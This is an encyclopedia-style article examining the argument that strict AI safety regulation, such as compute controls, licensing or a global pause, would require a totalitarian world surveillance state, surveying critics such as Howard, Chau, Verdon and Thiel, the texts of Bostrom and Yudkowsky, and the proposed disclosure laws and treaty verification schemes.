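# The claim that AI safety governance would require a totalitarian world surveillance state

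## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

The claim that AI safety governance would require a totalitarian world surveillance state is an argument against strict regulation of artificial intelligence. Its proponents hold that only a global power that watches everyone could enforce limits on AI chips, licences for AI developers or a worldwide halt to AI training. The argument took its present form in 2023, the year extinction risk from AI "went mainstream" (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, 2023). Accelerationists are its loudest proponents, but some computer scientists who belong to no movement also make it, and a few people who fear advanced AI accept large parts of it.

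Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, and engineers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. The supply chain for the chips is short: Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and ASML builds the lithography machines TSMC needs. Would-be regulators tend to start with chips because they have to be manufactured and shipped, whereas anyone can copy software for free. Compute controls are rules that track, license or limit AI chips, data centres or training runs.

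Under licensing, a developer needs official permission before training or releasing certain AI models. The proposal that drew most of the criticism was "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety", a July 2023 white paper, many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. It called for safety standards for the most capable models and for ways to make developers comply, with licences as one option. Licensing affects open-weight models most, because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone with suitable hardware to run and cannot recall them afterwards.

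A pause is an agreed halt to training above some level of compute or ability. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* distinguishes moratoriums that end quickly, such as the voluntary 1974 halt to recombinant DNA research, from those that become indefinite bans. A six-month halt is much easier to enforce than one that has to hold for decades while chips get cheaper. Either kind needs verification, which means ways for the parties to check that the others comply.

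Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that favours building AI as fast as possible and opposes central control of it. Its best-known voice was a pseudonymous X account, "Based Beff Jezos". According to Reason's article *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), Forbes identified the man behind the account in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum-computing engineer who had co-founded the chip start-up Extropic. The movement caught the attention of figures including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*.

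### The argument in four premises

Critics rarely write the argument out in full. Put together from their texts, it has four premises:

1. Safety advocates believe that a single dangerous AI outside anyone's control could cause a catastrophe.
2. Control must therefore reach every actor who could build one, in every country.
3. Such reach requires someone to watch all significant computing, and a global enforcer to act on what the watchers find.
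4. Whoever held such power would abuse it, or the power would become permanent.

Premise 1 describes a belief, so a critic can make the argument without holding that belief, and most of the critics below don't hold it. Premise 2 follows only if many actors could build the dangerous thing; if only five companies could, only those five would need to be controlled. Premise 3 depends almost entirely on what counts as "significant". Inspectors could watch a few hundred large data centres, but watching every gaming PC would take a secret police. Premise 4 is a political forecast. History makes it easy to take seriously, but a state can abuse a power without becoming totalitarian.

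The slogan also combines four things that can exist separately. Worldwide reach is the mildest. Treaties on nuclear weapons bind most countries, though no world government enforces them. A state can surveil individuals without worldwide reach, as the Stasi did in East Germany. A world government would be a single authority over all states, but in principle it could have courts, elections and narrow powers. A totalitarian state recognises no limit to its authority and seeks to control all of public and private life. Even if AI rules need worldwide reach, it doesn't follow that they need any of the other three.

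People make three versions of the claim, which differ in strength. The necessity claim is that effective controls are impossible without tyranny, and one workable scheme under ordinary law would refute it. The likelihood claim is that controls make tyranny more probable. Testing it requires estimating how probable tyranny would be without them, in a world where a few companies or one government might own the most powerful AI. The tools claim is only that controls create tools, such as chip tracking or a licensing board, that a tyrant could later use.

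The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explained the reasoning behind the tools claim in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), published on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. The US Department of War had declared the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk because Anthropic refused to let it use the company's models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Patel argued that once mass surveillance is technically possible, only the political expectation that "this is not something we do here" prevents an authoritarian state. He also warned that broad AI regulation could end in state control. But the Anthropic case arose from the capacity AI itself provided and from pressure by a government that already had power over a private company, not from a safety rule.

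### From the data centre to the laptop

Jeremy Howard, of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, gives the fullest defence of the step from premise 2 to premise 3 in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay he wrote against "Frontier AI Regulation". He argues that a powerful model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will do no harm when people use it. A regulator who insists on that guarantee has to keep the model itself from the public and allow access only through a narrow service such as ChatGPT. Whoever holds the full model then has an enormous advantage, which gives everyone else a motive to get one. They can steal it, since a model is a file of numbers, or spend about $100 million (Howard's figure for 2023) to train their own.

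Howard also argues that limits on compute won't help. Gamers' graphics cards are the same hardware that trains AI models, the world then had more of this capacity in gaming than in AI, and volunteers could pool their machines over the internet, as they had for the research project Folding@home. Howard cites Yo Shavit, an AI policy expert on the other side of the debate, who had examined ways to monitor AI chips so that governments could check each other's compliance with rules on training. Shavit remarked that exhaustive enforcement in hardware would mean policing citizens' personal computers, "which would be highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Howard answers that enforcement will fail if it spares personal computers, so bombing data centres and "global surveillance of all computers" are the only way to get the compliance that the white paper asks for.

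This argument rests on an engineering claim, that scattered home computers can train models as dangerous as those from large data centres. In 2023 Howard could cite only one company's decentralised cloud and some encouraging research, which fell well short of demonstrating it. The other half of the essay argues that a board deciding who may build the most powerful technology on the planet would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world", and that the leading companies would have strong reasons to try to capture it. That is a claim about likelihood, and it would hold even if the engineering claim were false and nobody inspected personal computers. Howard would rather regulate high-risk uses, require disclosure and harden sensitive equipment such as DNA printers.

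Julian Togelius, a computer scientist who is not an accelerationist spokesman, reaches the same conclusion in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* (2023). He first contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which require uranium, specialised centrifuges, billions of dollars and thousands of people, and have only one practical use, so a treaty can track them with little loss to the public. AI is a loose family of methods built on matrix multiplication, which any computer can do. If a law restricts models above a certain number of parameters, he argues, researchers will switch to many small models that communicate, or to some method nobody has thought of yet. An effective law would therefore have to empower some body to monitor what people compute on their own devices, under an ever-changing definition of AI. Togelius thinks the result "would make Stasi and Big Brother blush", and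 sees no credible existential threat that might justify it.

The point about parameters is a good one, but it has less force against a rule that counts FLOP, which applies whatever the algorithm. A new method could still fall under the threshold by needing fewer FLOP. Even if any AI method can in principle run on a laptop, it doesn't follow that a laptop can train the AI that safety advocates fear, and Howard's own figure of $100 million illustrates the difference.

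In *AI doomers will doom us*, Haldar argues that AI controls would expand step by step. Inspectors would look into every data centre, and manufacturers would build tamper-proof chips that report suspicious training runs. Because people could also train AI on ordinary processors, the police would have to watch all computation, and encryption would have to be eliminated. They would then have to guard every chip factory, search for hidden ones and monitor electricity use, and the new authority would soon find other technologies to forbid. Haldar also cites nuclear weapons and the 1975 Asilomar conference, at which biologists agreed on limits to their own DNA research, as cases in which humanity did restrain itself. Neither case fits the argument well, because if those restraints worked without a police state, global restraint as such doesn't require one. The argument then depends on Togelius's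 reasons for thinking AI is different.

By 2025 critics had more concrete proposals to criticise. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, set out what a halt would require. *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025) calls it an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap" and lists chip tracking, centralised data centres, kill switches in hardware and enforced limits on algorithms. The first three apply to chips and the buildings that house them, while limits on algorithms would restrict research itself. The critic argues that the roadmap would also undo personal freedom, largely through corruption and abuse (premise 4).

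### Chau's reading of "Frontier AI Regulation"

The writer Brian Chau makes the claim in the title of his From the New World article, *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*. He reads the white paper "Frontier AI Regulation" as the work of people from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and says they have independently concluded that "total authoritarianism is necessary". The paper names three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, it is hard to make a released model safe, and models spread quickly. Chau calls all three "synonyms for freedom". By his account, they mean that people can easily innovate with machine learning, that they can easily build on it, and that the First Amendment gives them the right to share it.

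Chau also disputes premise 1, saying that the paper's examples of benefit come from real use while its examples of harm are hypothetical. Chau argues that the equipment required and the danger to themselves, rather than a lack of designs, stop people from making biological weapons.

Despite the title, Chau then concedes that the plan is aimed at AI and hardware companies and so "at least doesn't include normal users". Chau compares it favourably with the programme of "AI Ethics" campaigners, who want to police what AI systems write and draw, and hence, in Chau's view, ordinary speech. But Chau fears that regulators could later capture the companies and deputise them "to censor or otherwise attack individuals", citing social media censorship, drug regulation and civil rights law.

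The claim is about likelihood, and the worry is reasonable. Chau writes that the plan would work "if not stopped by legislators, voters, or courts", and a state that those three can stop is not totalitarian, though Chau doubts that the constitution alone would hold officials back. The support for "no one disagrees" is an exchange at an EA conference in London and replies Chau reports having met, to the effect that we will all die without totalitarianism. Near the end, Chau uses quotation marks for a confession, worded by Chau, in which the people behind the white paper declare that totalitarian crackdowns are necessary and freedom is the enemy.

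### Verdon and Andreessen

Verdon makes a different argument about surveillance in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, a conversation recorded shortly after the Forbes story, and calls safety "the perfect cover for centralization of power". Verdon argues that someone who is 99.9999 per cent safe can always want another nine, and that each extra nine requires more access to what people do, until the authorities ask for everything. Verdon adds that advocates of AI safety "have proposed having a global panopticon", a term for a prison designed so that one guard can see every inmate. Verdon doesn't name these advocates, but critics usually cite Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world".

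In this version, the desire for certainty leads to wider control, no matter how few people could build a dangerous AI. The same reasoning would apply to aircraft and medicines, but regulators there stop when a further gain in reliability would cost more than the public will pay.

Verdon also fears a "government backed AI cartel", in which large companies and the state jointly monopolize AI, and proposes "separation of AI and state" and open models that stay close behind the leaders. Verdon wants many more kinds of AI hardware too, because the chip supply chain is so short that whoever seized Nvidia, TSMC or ASML would control the field. But the short supply chain is also what lets a regulator watch a few companies and leave individuals alone, so the more Verdon succeeds in diversifying hardware, the truer premise 3 becomes. The dispute continued in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026),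 where Verdon and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, debated whether anyone can or should steer AI. Buterin would rather speed up defensive technologies in particular.

Andreessen mostly disputes premise 1. Andreessen (2023) describes AI as a technology that people own and control like any other, and in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* he argues that machines have no inherent drive to conquer because they did not evolve through billions of years of conflict. In a16z's *Why AI Will Save the World*, he calls the safety camp's position "a conspiracy theory about math and code" that is "already calling for physical violence". Fortune (2023) reported that he also makes a slippery-slope argument, but it runs from limits on "egregiously terrible" chatbot output to ever wider censorship and does not involve chips. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own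 cause* (2023) describes his later "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" as mostly a statement of faith in technology and of a "libertarian-ish aversion to regulation". These texts argue that control is needless and censorious, not that it could only work as a world police state. Andreessen's views still carry weight in Washington, and CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* introduces him as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

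### Agreement and denial among the worried

Some people accept both the danger and premise 3. One is the venture capitalist Albert Wenger, whose *AI Safety Between Scylla and Charybdis and an Unpopular Way Forward* (Continuations) cites research on how language models could widen access to pandemic agents and on how cheaply anyone can strip the safety training from an open-weight model. Wenger argues that oversight means governments must suppress open publication, then decide who may buy faster chips, and then who may see new algorithms. Wenger proposes giving up privacy and keeping the state small instead. In a "post privacy world", most information would be public by default, and neighbours would notice someone keeping a bioweapon in the basement. Few readers will want that bargain, but it shows that one can accept surveillance of individuals while rejecting the government that supposedly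 comes with it.

In 2023 an AI policy specialist put the claim more bluntly, writing on Twitter that no plausible plan for a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) avoids both global surveillance and globally centralised power. One reader of *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* took it to argue that such a pause would require global totalitarianism. The reader replied that even if it did, campaigning for a pause would barely raise the odds of totalitarianism, because people and states would abandon the pause first.

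Some people also fear central control but deny that it is inevitable. Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path* describes two disasters to avoid, chaos and "dystopian centralized control". Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) accepts that concentrated power could be the default path, but argues that legislators and institutions can still choose another.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter on AI, rejected the claim in mid-2023, writing that nobody was actually proposing a global surveillance state. Mowshowitz argued that governments can regulate advanced chips as they regulate other goods, because the chips are among the hardest objects to make and their supply chain has several bottlenecks. A government could track the chips with technology already found in every smartphone, and design the system to reveal a location only when enough chips are gathered in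 one place to break the rule. Training takes far longer than a few hours, which leaves time to get a search warrant. Mowshowitz asked which existing laws would escape the label if banning one thing and enforcing the ban were enough to make a surveillance state. In Mowshowitz's view, the real break with normal practice would be enforcement against countries that refuse to sign, in extreme cases by force.

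A published reply disputed the optimism. It quoted the policy specialist's tweet as evidence that the fear had a real basis. Mowshowitz had relied on Shavit's scheme to claim that monitoring can preserve privacy, but the respondent noted that Shavit had described it as a high-level design with open problems. If training over the internet came to work well, monitoring data centres would no longer be enough, and the respondent expected the monitoring to become more invasive. The respondent also argued that governments would install whatever system they preferred, which was unlikely to be the one that collects the least data, and that once AIs do much of the important thinking, a state that decides which AIs may exist holds a frightening power. The respondent accepted that such power might still be necessary to avert something worse, and asked only that its advocates say so openly.

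The tweet is weak evidence, since predicting surveillance is different from proposing it. The objection about which system governments would really choose is much harder to answer, and clever chip design can't resolve it. On internet training, the two disagreed less than they seemed to. Mowshowitz had already granted that in a few decades dangerous training might need so little compute, and ordinary hardware might provide so much, that governments would have to either restrict everyone's computers or let anyone in the world train an AGI.

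## Did Bostrom and Yudkowsky call for a world surveillance state?

The "global panopticon" that Verdon attributes to AI safety advocates almost certainly comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in the journal Global Policy in 2019. Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and his paper is about dangerous technology in general. Critics also quote an essay about AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for TIME in March 2023. They often treat the two texts as one programme, although Bostrom and Yudkowsky had different dangers in mind and asked for different things.

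### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares human invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, and nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn.

Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard can't persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. If the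 government bans physics, the banned physicists start to wonder why, and some of them work it out. If it confiscates glass and batteries, people hide some. After a few cities are destroyed, the authorities execute people on the spot for owning forbidden materials, and rely on informers, police raids and constant digital monitoring. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

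The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's exact version, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. The default condition, which is roughly the present state of the world, has three features:

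- States can't watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something highly illegal.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

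Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He then looks for ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He considers stopping all invention unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He thinks changing people's motives would help only a little. That leaves much stronger policing within states and much stronger governance between them.

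### The freedom tag

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" in a "patriot monitoring station", who can question the wearer, ask for a better view or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human overseers watch the officers.

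Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to about US$140 per person per year, everyone in the world could wear freedom tags for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion, which is below 1 per cent only if GDP is measured at purchasing power parity. He adds that the system would plausibly save money, because many kinds of crime could almost disappear. In a footnote, he says he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of all the ways someone could use such a system.

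The strongest support for the critics' reading is in the policy summary at the front of Bostrom's paper. He considers a discovery, for example in synthetic biology, that might let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with readily available materials. To be able to deal with inventions of this type in general, he writes, civilisation "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". In some scenarios the system would have to exist before the invention did. This is a strong claim, but it is limited to weapons that almost anyone could make from common materials, and to a defence that works against all of them, including those nobody has foreseen. The next item in the summary describes narrower measures that give partial protection, such as background checks in some laboratories and a few closely monitored firms that make DNA to order.

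### Where AI comes into the paper

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and surveillance of individuals is central to only one of them, Type 1 ("easy nukes"), in which destruction becomes too easy. In Type 2a, a few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do it, for example because whoever launches a nuclear strike first will survive. Type 2b covers damage that adds up from the small acts of many people, as in a much worse version of global warming. Type 0 covers accidents, in which a technology carries a hidden risk that its inventors overlook.

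Bostrom puts AI mainly in Type 2a, listing it with biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing and swarms of killer drones as something that might give states a strong incentive to do harm. In a footnote he gives the race to build superintelligence as a real-world case, in which a leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who will take greater risks. His remedy for Type 2a is a body that can make states keep agreements, with inspections as intrusive as the case requires. Freedom tags would do little to reduce Type 2a risks, and he thinks stronger domestic surveillance could just as easily make conflict between states worse.

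That remedy is still drastic. Bostrom has in mind an institution "capable of imposing its will on any nation", and he grants that his hypothesis would allow a single dominant superpower to fill that role. The paper therefore gives critics more support on world government than on the panopticon. But Bostrom also worries about how rulers could use AI. Another footnote describes a centralised AI police force that suppresses all resistance, so that leaders could kill much of their own population without fear of revolt. He classes this as a Type 2a vulnerability too.

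Advanced chips have such a short supply chain that they are much more like enriched uranium than like the ingredients of "easy nukes." Bostrom calls restricting access to materials and instruments "a great way to mitigate" some threats, but says that it fails where the ingredients are already everywhere, as glass and batteries are. The comparison with uranium applies only to training, not to models that a developer has already published. If people could train dangerous models on ordinary computers, AI would become a Type 1 problem and the panopticon passage would apply to it. Howard and Togelius make roughly that assumption, but Bostrom doesn't make it in the paper.

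### Analysis or recommendation?

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about technological progress, reads the paper as a plan and argues that the plan would fail. He says dangerous technologies usually have several antidotes. Strict laboratory controls are one defense against bioterrorism, but so are cheap vaccines and better protective equipment. When more people are inventing at once, an antidote is more likely to arrive before the danger or along with it, and faster progress shortens any gap between them. A regulator who tries to block dangerous inventions will block some antidotes by mistake. The rules will also mostly restrict those who obey them. A ban on enriching uranium with lasers would stop General Electric and Hitachi but not North Korea. Tabarrok thinks a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk overall.

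These are serious objections to a world state, though the argument about antidotes works only if civilisation can survive the wait for one. The critique is less reliable as an account of what Bostrom wrote. Tabarrok quotes him as finding it "unacceptable" for even a single state to lack the machinery for continuous surveillance of its citizens, but Bostrom wrote that about an imagined biological weapon so powerful that a single malicious use could kill billions. Tabarrok's quotation also stops before a passage in brackets where Bostrom allows "whatever other mechanisms" would prevent misuse just as reliably. Tabarrok then considers what follows if even a small credence in the hypothesis requires controlling everyone on earth, which Bostrom does not claim. Bostrom offers one reason in favour of surveillance and global governance, and says that its strength is roughly proportional to the probability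 that the hypothesis is true.

Bostrom's defenders reply that he analyses surveillance without recommending it, and several passages support them. Bostrom warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority control private life. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, he writes, it could be "game over for political progress". He also says the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments".

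But Bostrom isn't quite neutral either. He says he will write "almost nothing about the potential downsides", because people already know them, so he gives far more room to the case in favour. He argues that a warning might come only hours or days before disaster, and suggests that states could build a surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" and proposes safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to consent before the system runs. He thinks that even if the project made tyranny more likely, "it might be worth accepting that risk".

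Bostrom has also emphasized surveillance in his talks. At TED in 2019 he described the wearable tag to a general audience, and viewers are likely to remember a necklace of cameras better than the conditions attached to it. Journalists sometimes omit those conditions too. An article that Reader Supported News republished as *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession* describes Bostrom's paper as "proposing to erect an emergency system of global governance". More accurately, Bostrom wants readers to consider mass surveillance a serious option but declines to give a verdict on it, a position that people who distrust state power may also reasonably object to.

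Since then Bostrom has talked more about the danger of tyranny and less about the need for control. In a November 2023 interview with UnHerd he said that a "global totalitarian surveillance dystopia" could count as an existential catastrophe if it were bad enough and nobody could ever overthrow it. He warned that a regime might make itself immune to overthrow by using AI to work out what each citizen thinks of the government and write persuasive messages for each one. He also worried that fear might lead to a permanent ban on AI, which he thought unlikely but very bad, though he still wanted slightly more concern about the risks than there was. According to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on the interview, a supporter of rapid AI development announced that Bostrom "regrets focusing on AI risk", and the economist Tyler Cowen linked to the post with the words "Nick Bostrom no longer the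 Antichrist".

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. If people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because it would cure ageing, then launching it raises life expectancy as long as the probability that it immediately kills everyone is below about 97 per cent. Even a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 more years gives a life expectancy of 42 years. When he adds safety research that lowers the risk over time, the best option in many versions of the model is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

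The same paper lists fourteen ways a pause could do harm. One is that governments build a strong control apparatus to enforce it and "the future shifts in a more totalitarian direction". Another is that an exemption for national security moves AI work into the military and makes a coup more likely. Bostrom gives no probability for either. Accelerationists cite him as an advocate of the panopticon, but by 2026 the mathematician Olle Häggström had attacked the paper as an argument for accelerationism, which Häggström finds abhorrent under present circumstances.

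### Yudkowsky's essay in TIME

Yudkowsky wrote "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down" a week after an open letter called for a six-month pause by AI laboratories. He thought this was far too little, because he expected that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions would kill everyone on earth.

Yudkowsky calls for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, states would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and "track all GPUs sold". They would also cap the compute that anyone may use for training, and lower the cap over the years as algorithms improve. If a country outside the agreement were building a cluster, states should fear a broken moratorium more than a shooting war, and "be willing to destroy a rogue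 datacenter by airstrike". He adds that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if preventing large training runs requires it.

In the essay, Yudkowsky doesn't ask governments to monitor individuals, read their messages or inspect what they do at home, and he doesn't propose a world government. States would make and enforce the agreement. Tracking every GPU would affect private people, because gamers buy GPUs too, but a record of sales is more like a register of cars or firearms than a camera worn around the neck. The falling ceiling on computing power is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to keep the controls narrow. Yudkowsky doesn't say where it would stop, and if it fell far enough, it would restrict ordinary computers.

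The essay immediately became famous, mostly for its most violent sentence, which was about airstrikes. The day after it appeared, a reporter at a White House briefing asked about its prediction that everyone would die, and people laughed. Andreessen's complaint about calls for violence fits the airstrike passage better than anything else the safety camp had published.

A more careful objection is that Yudkowsky would have the treaty's members bomb countries that never agreed to the moratorium, although a treaty normally binds only the states that consent to it. A group of powerful countries would decide what the rest may build and would kill people to enforce the decision. One can find that intolerable without calling it a surveillance state. Israel set some precedent in 1981 when it bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, and the UN Security Council condemned the attack. The attack did not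 lead to a world government, but the condemnation is a fair indication of how other states would regard a policy of such strikes.

Yudkowsky soon published a clarification. He argued that laws and treaties ultimately rest on force, and said he had been open about this so that readers could judge whether his proposal demanded too much. He wanted any force to come from states, under rules that everyone knew in advance, and denied encouraging individuals to attack anyone. He also denied calling for a nuclear first strike, since accepting some risk of nuclear war is different from starting one. The clarification addresses the charge of incitement but not the objection about consent.

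Yudkowsky's later proposals go further in restricting research. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, calls for a global ban that, in Bostrom's summary, covers advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. MIRI published a draft agreement with detailed terms in the same year. Inspectors can count chips without reading anyone's notes, but a ban on research concerns what people think up, write down and tell each other. Critics concerned about privacy will find more to object to in the research ban than in the TIME essay.

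Yudkowsky does not want the ban to be permanent. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote in 2022 that MIRI's leaders would consider never building AGI "the worst catastrophe in history", in a post that *Bostrom Goes Unheard* reproduces. This long-term aim is relevant to judging their motives, though it would matter less to someone who had to live their whole life under the ban.

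### Thiel's "legionnaires"

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, includes Bostrom and Yudkowsky in a theory about the Antichrist. For Thiel, the Antichrist is a person or system that unites the world under one state and comes to power by constantly talking about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety". In an interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *Part II* (2024), he describes what he calls the Bostrom argument, which begins with effective global government and extremely effective policing. For AI, he says, this means that nobody may program it, so someone has to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".

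Bostrom's 2019 paper does mention keystrokes, remarking that the authorities in his panopticon wouldn't need to break encryption because they could see everything people type. But he was describing a defence against weapons that anyone could make, and it was Thiel who applied it to AI programming. Thiel also says Bostrom wants to force people "to not have too diverse a set of views". Bostrom does discuss changing people's motives, mainly the wish to destroy, but concludes that this would give "only very partial protection". The interviewer also misquoted Bostrom, reading out one of his sentences with a list of "nukes, pandemic dangers, techno threats" that is not in the original.

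In 2025 Thiel gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science". Gizmodo reported that in the opening lecture he said this century's Antichrist would be a Luddite, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". Yudkowsky wants a treaty to stop one branch of computer science, and in the TIME essay he considered an exception for AI trained only on biology. Bostrom sees a strong reason for global governance, but he wants it so that science can safely continue.

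Thiel's complaint about emphasis is fairer. In the 2024 interview, he argued that people who list existential risks play down the danger of a world state because they see such a state as the solution to the other risks. Bostrom gave little space to the downsides in 2019, which supports this complaint, although by 2023 he was counting permanent tyranny among the existential risks himself. Thiel accepts that some technologies are dangerous but thinks a society without growth would be more dangerous still. His own business complicates his warning. According to Reason, the columnist Ross Douthat suggested to him that the Antichrist might find Palantir's technology useful.

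Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky proposed the state that Thiel fears, which watches every keystroke in order to stop AI. It combines ideas from both. Bostrom discussed total surveillance as a defence against weapons made from common materials, while Yudkowsky called for a halt to AI, which he would enforce by tracking chips and destroying data centres.

Another version of Thiel's argument doesn't rely on quotations from Bostrom or Yudkowsky. According to Fortune (2026), Thiel argues that AI safety researchers are naive rather than wicked, and that the treaties, common regulations and moratoriums they ask for would give some later power the institutions it needs to rule the world. This is the tools claim on a global scale, and neither author's intentions can refute it. Whether it is right depends on what AI inspectors and regulators could see and whom they could punish.

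## What would the proposed controls watch?

Proposals for controlling AI differ greatly in what officials could see and whom they could stop. The lightest are American state laws that make large developers publish safety documents, and the heaviest is a draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide. The licences discussed in "Frontier AI Regulation" fall between these, as does the US–China deal in *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters.

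| Control | Whom officials watch | What they see | Who can stop the activity | World authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State disclosure and audit laws | Large AI developers | Safety frameworks, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits | Nobody in advance; states can fine developers | No |
| Licensing | Developers of the most capable models | Risk assessments and test results | A national regulator | No |
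| Plan A | Chip makers, chip buyers, data centres, AI developers | Chip locations, training code and possibly users' data | The US or China | No, but two states dominate |
| Draft treaty to halt superintelligence | The same firms, plus AI researchers | Chip locations and uses, training runs, research | A coalition led by the US and China | A US–China council with worldwide reach |

### Disclosure laws and licences

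California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

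These laws cover a handful of companies and rely mainly on paperwork and fines. They are enough to refute the claim that all AI safety rules need a surveillance state. But an accelerationist can fairly answer that the laws are light because they let developers train whatever they like.

"Frontier AI Regulation" goes further, proposing that developers assess a model for dangerous abilities before release, let outside experts test it, use the results to decide whether and how to release it, and keep looking for new dangers afterwards. Developers would also have to register and report, so that regulators know what is coming. The paper considers licences, which aviation and medicines regulators already use, as well as fines and voluntary certification. The regulator would see test results and company records, and even Chau, who called the plan totalitarian, conceded that it leaves out normal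 users. But a national licence does not bind developers in other countries, so people who fear a single dangerous AI anywhere want a treaty.

### How inspectors would check a treaty

Most verification schemes start with hardware. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the computing power needed for frontier training has doubled about every six months for a decade, and large clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. A registry records who buys each chip and where it goes, and inspectors then visit to count the chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), physical inspections could begin immediately if states allowed access, and a more technical alternative is an on-chip function that proves the chip's location remotely.

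Inspectors can't determine what chips are doing just by counting them, because the same chips can train a new model or run a finished one for users, which engineers call inference. To tell the difference, inspectors could use functions built into the chips, taps on the network cables, or sensors that record power use from outside. They could also interview staff and protect whistleblowers. Designers want several of these methods to work independently, so that a treaty doesn't depend on any one of them.

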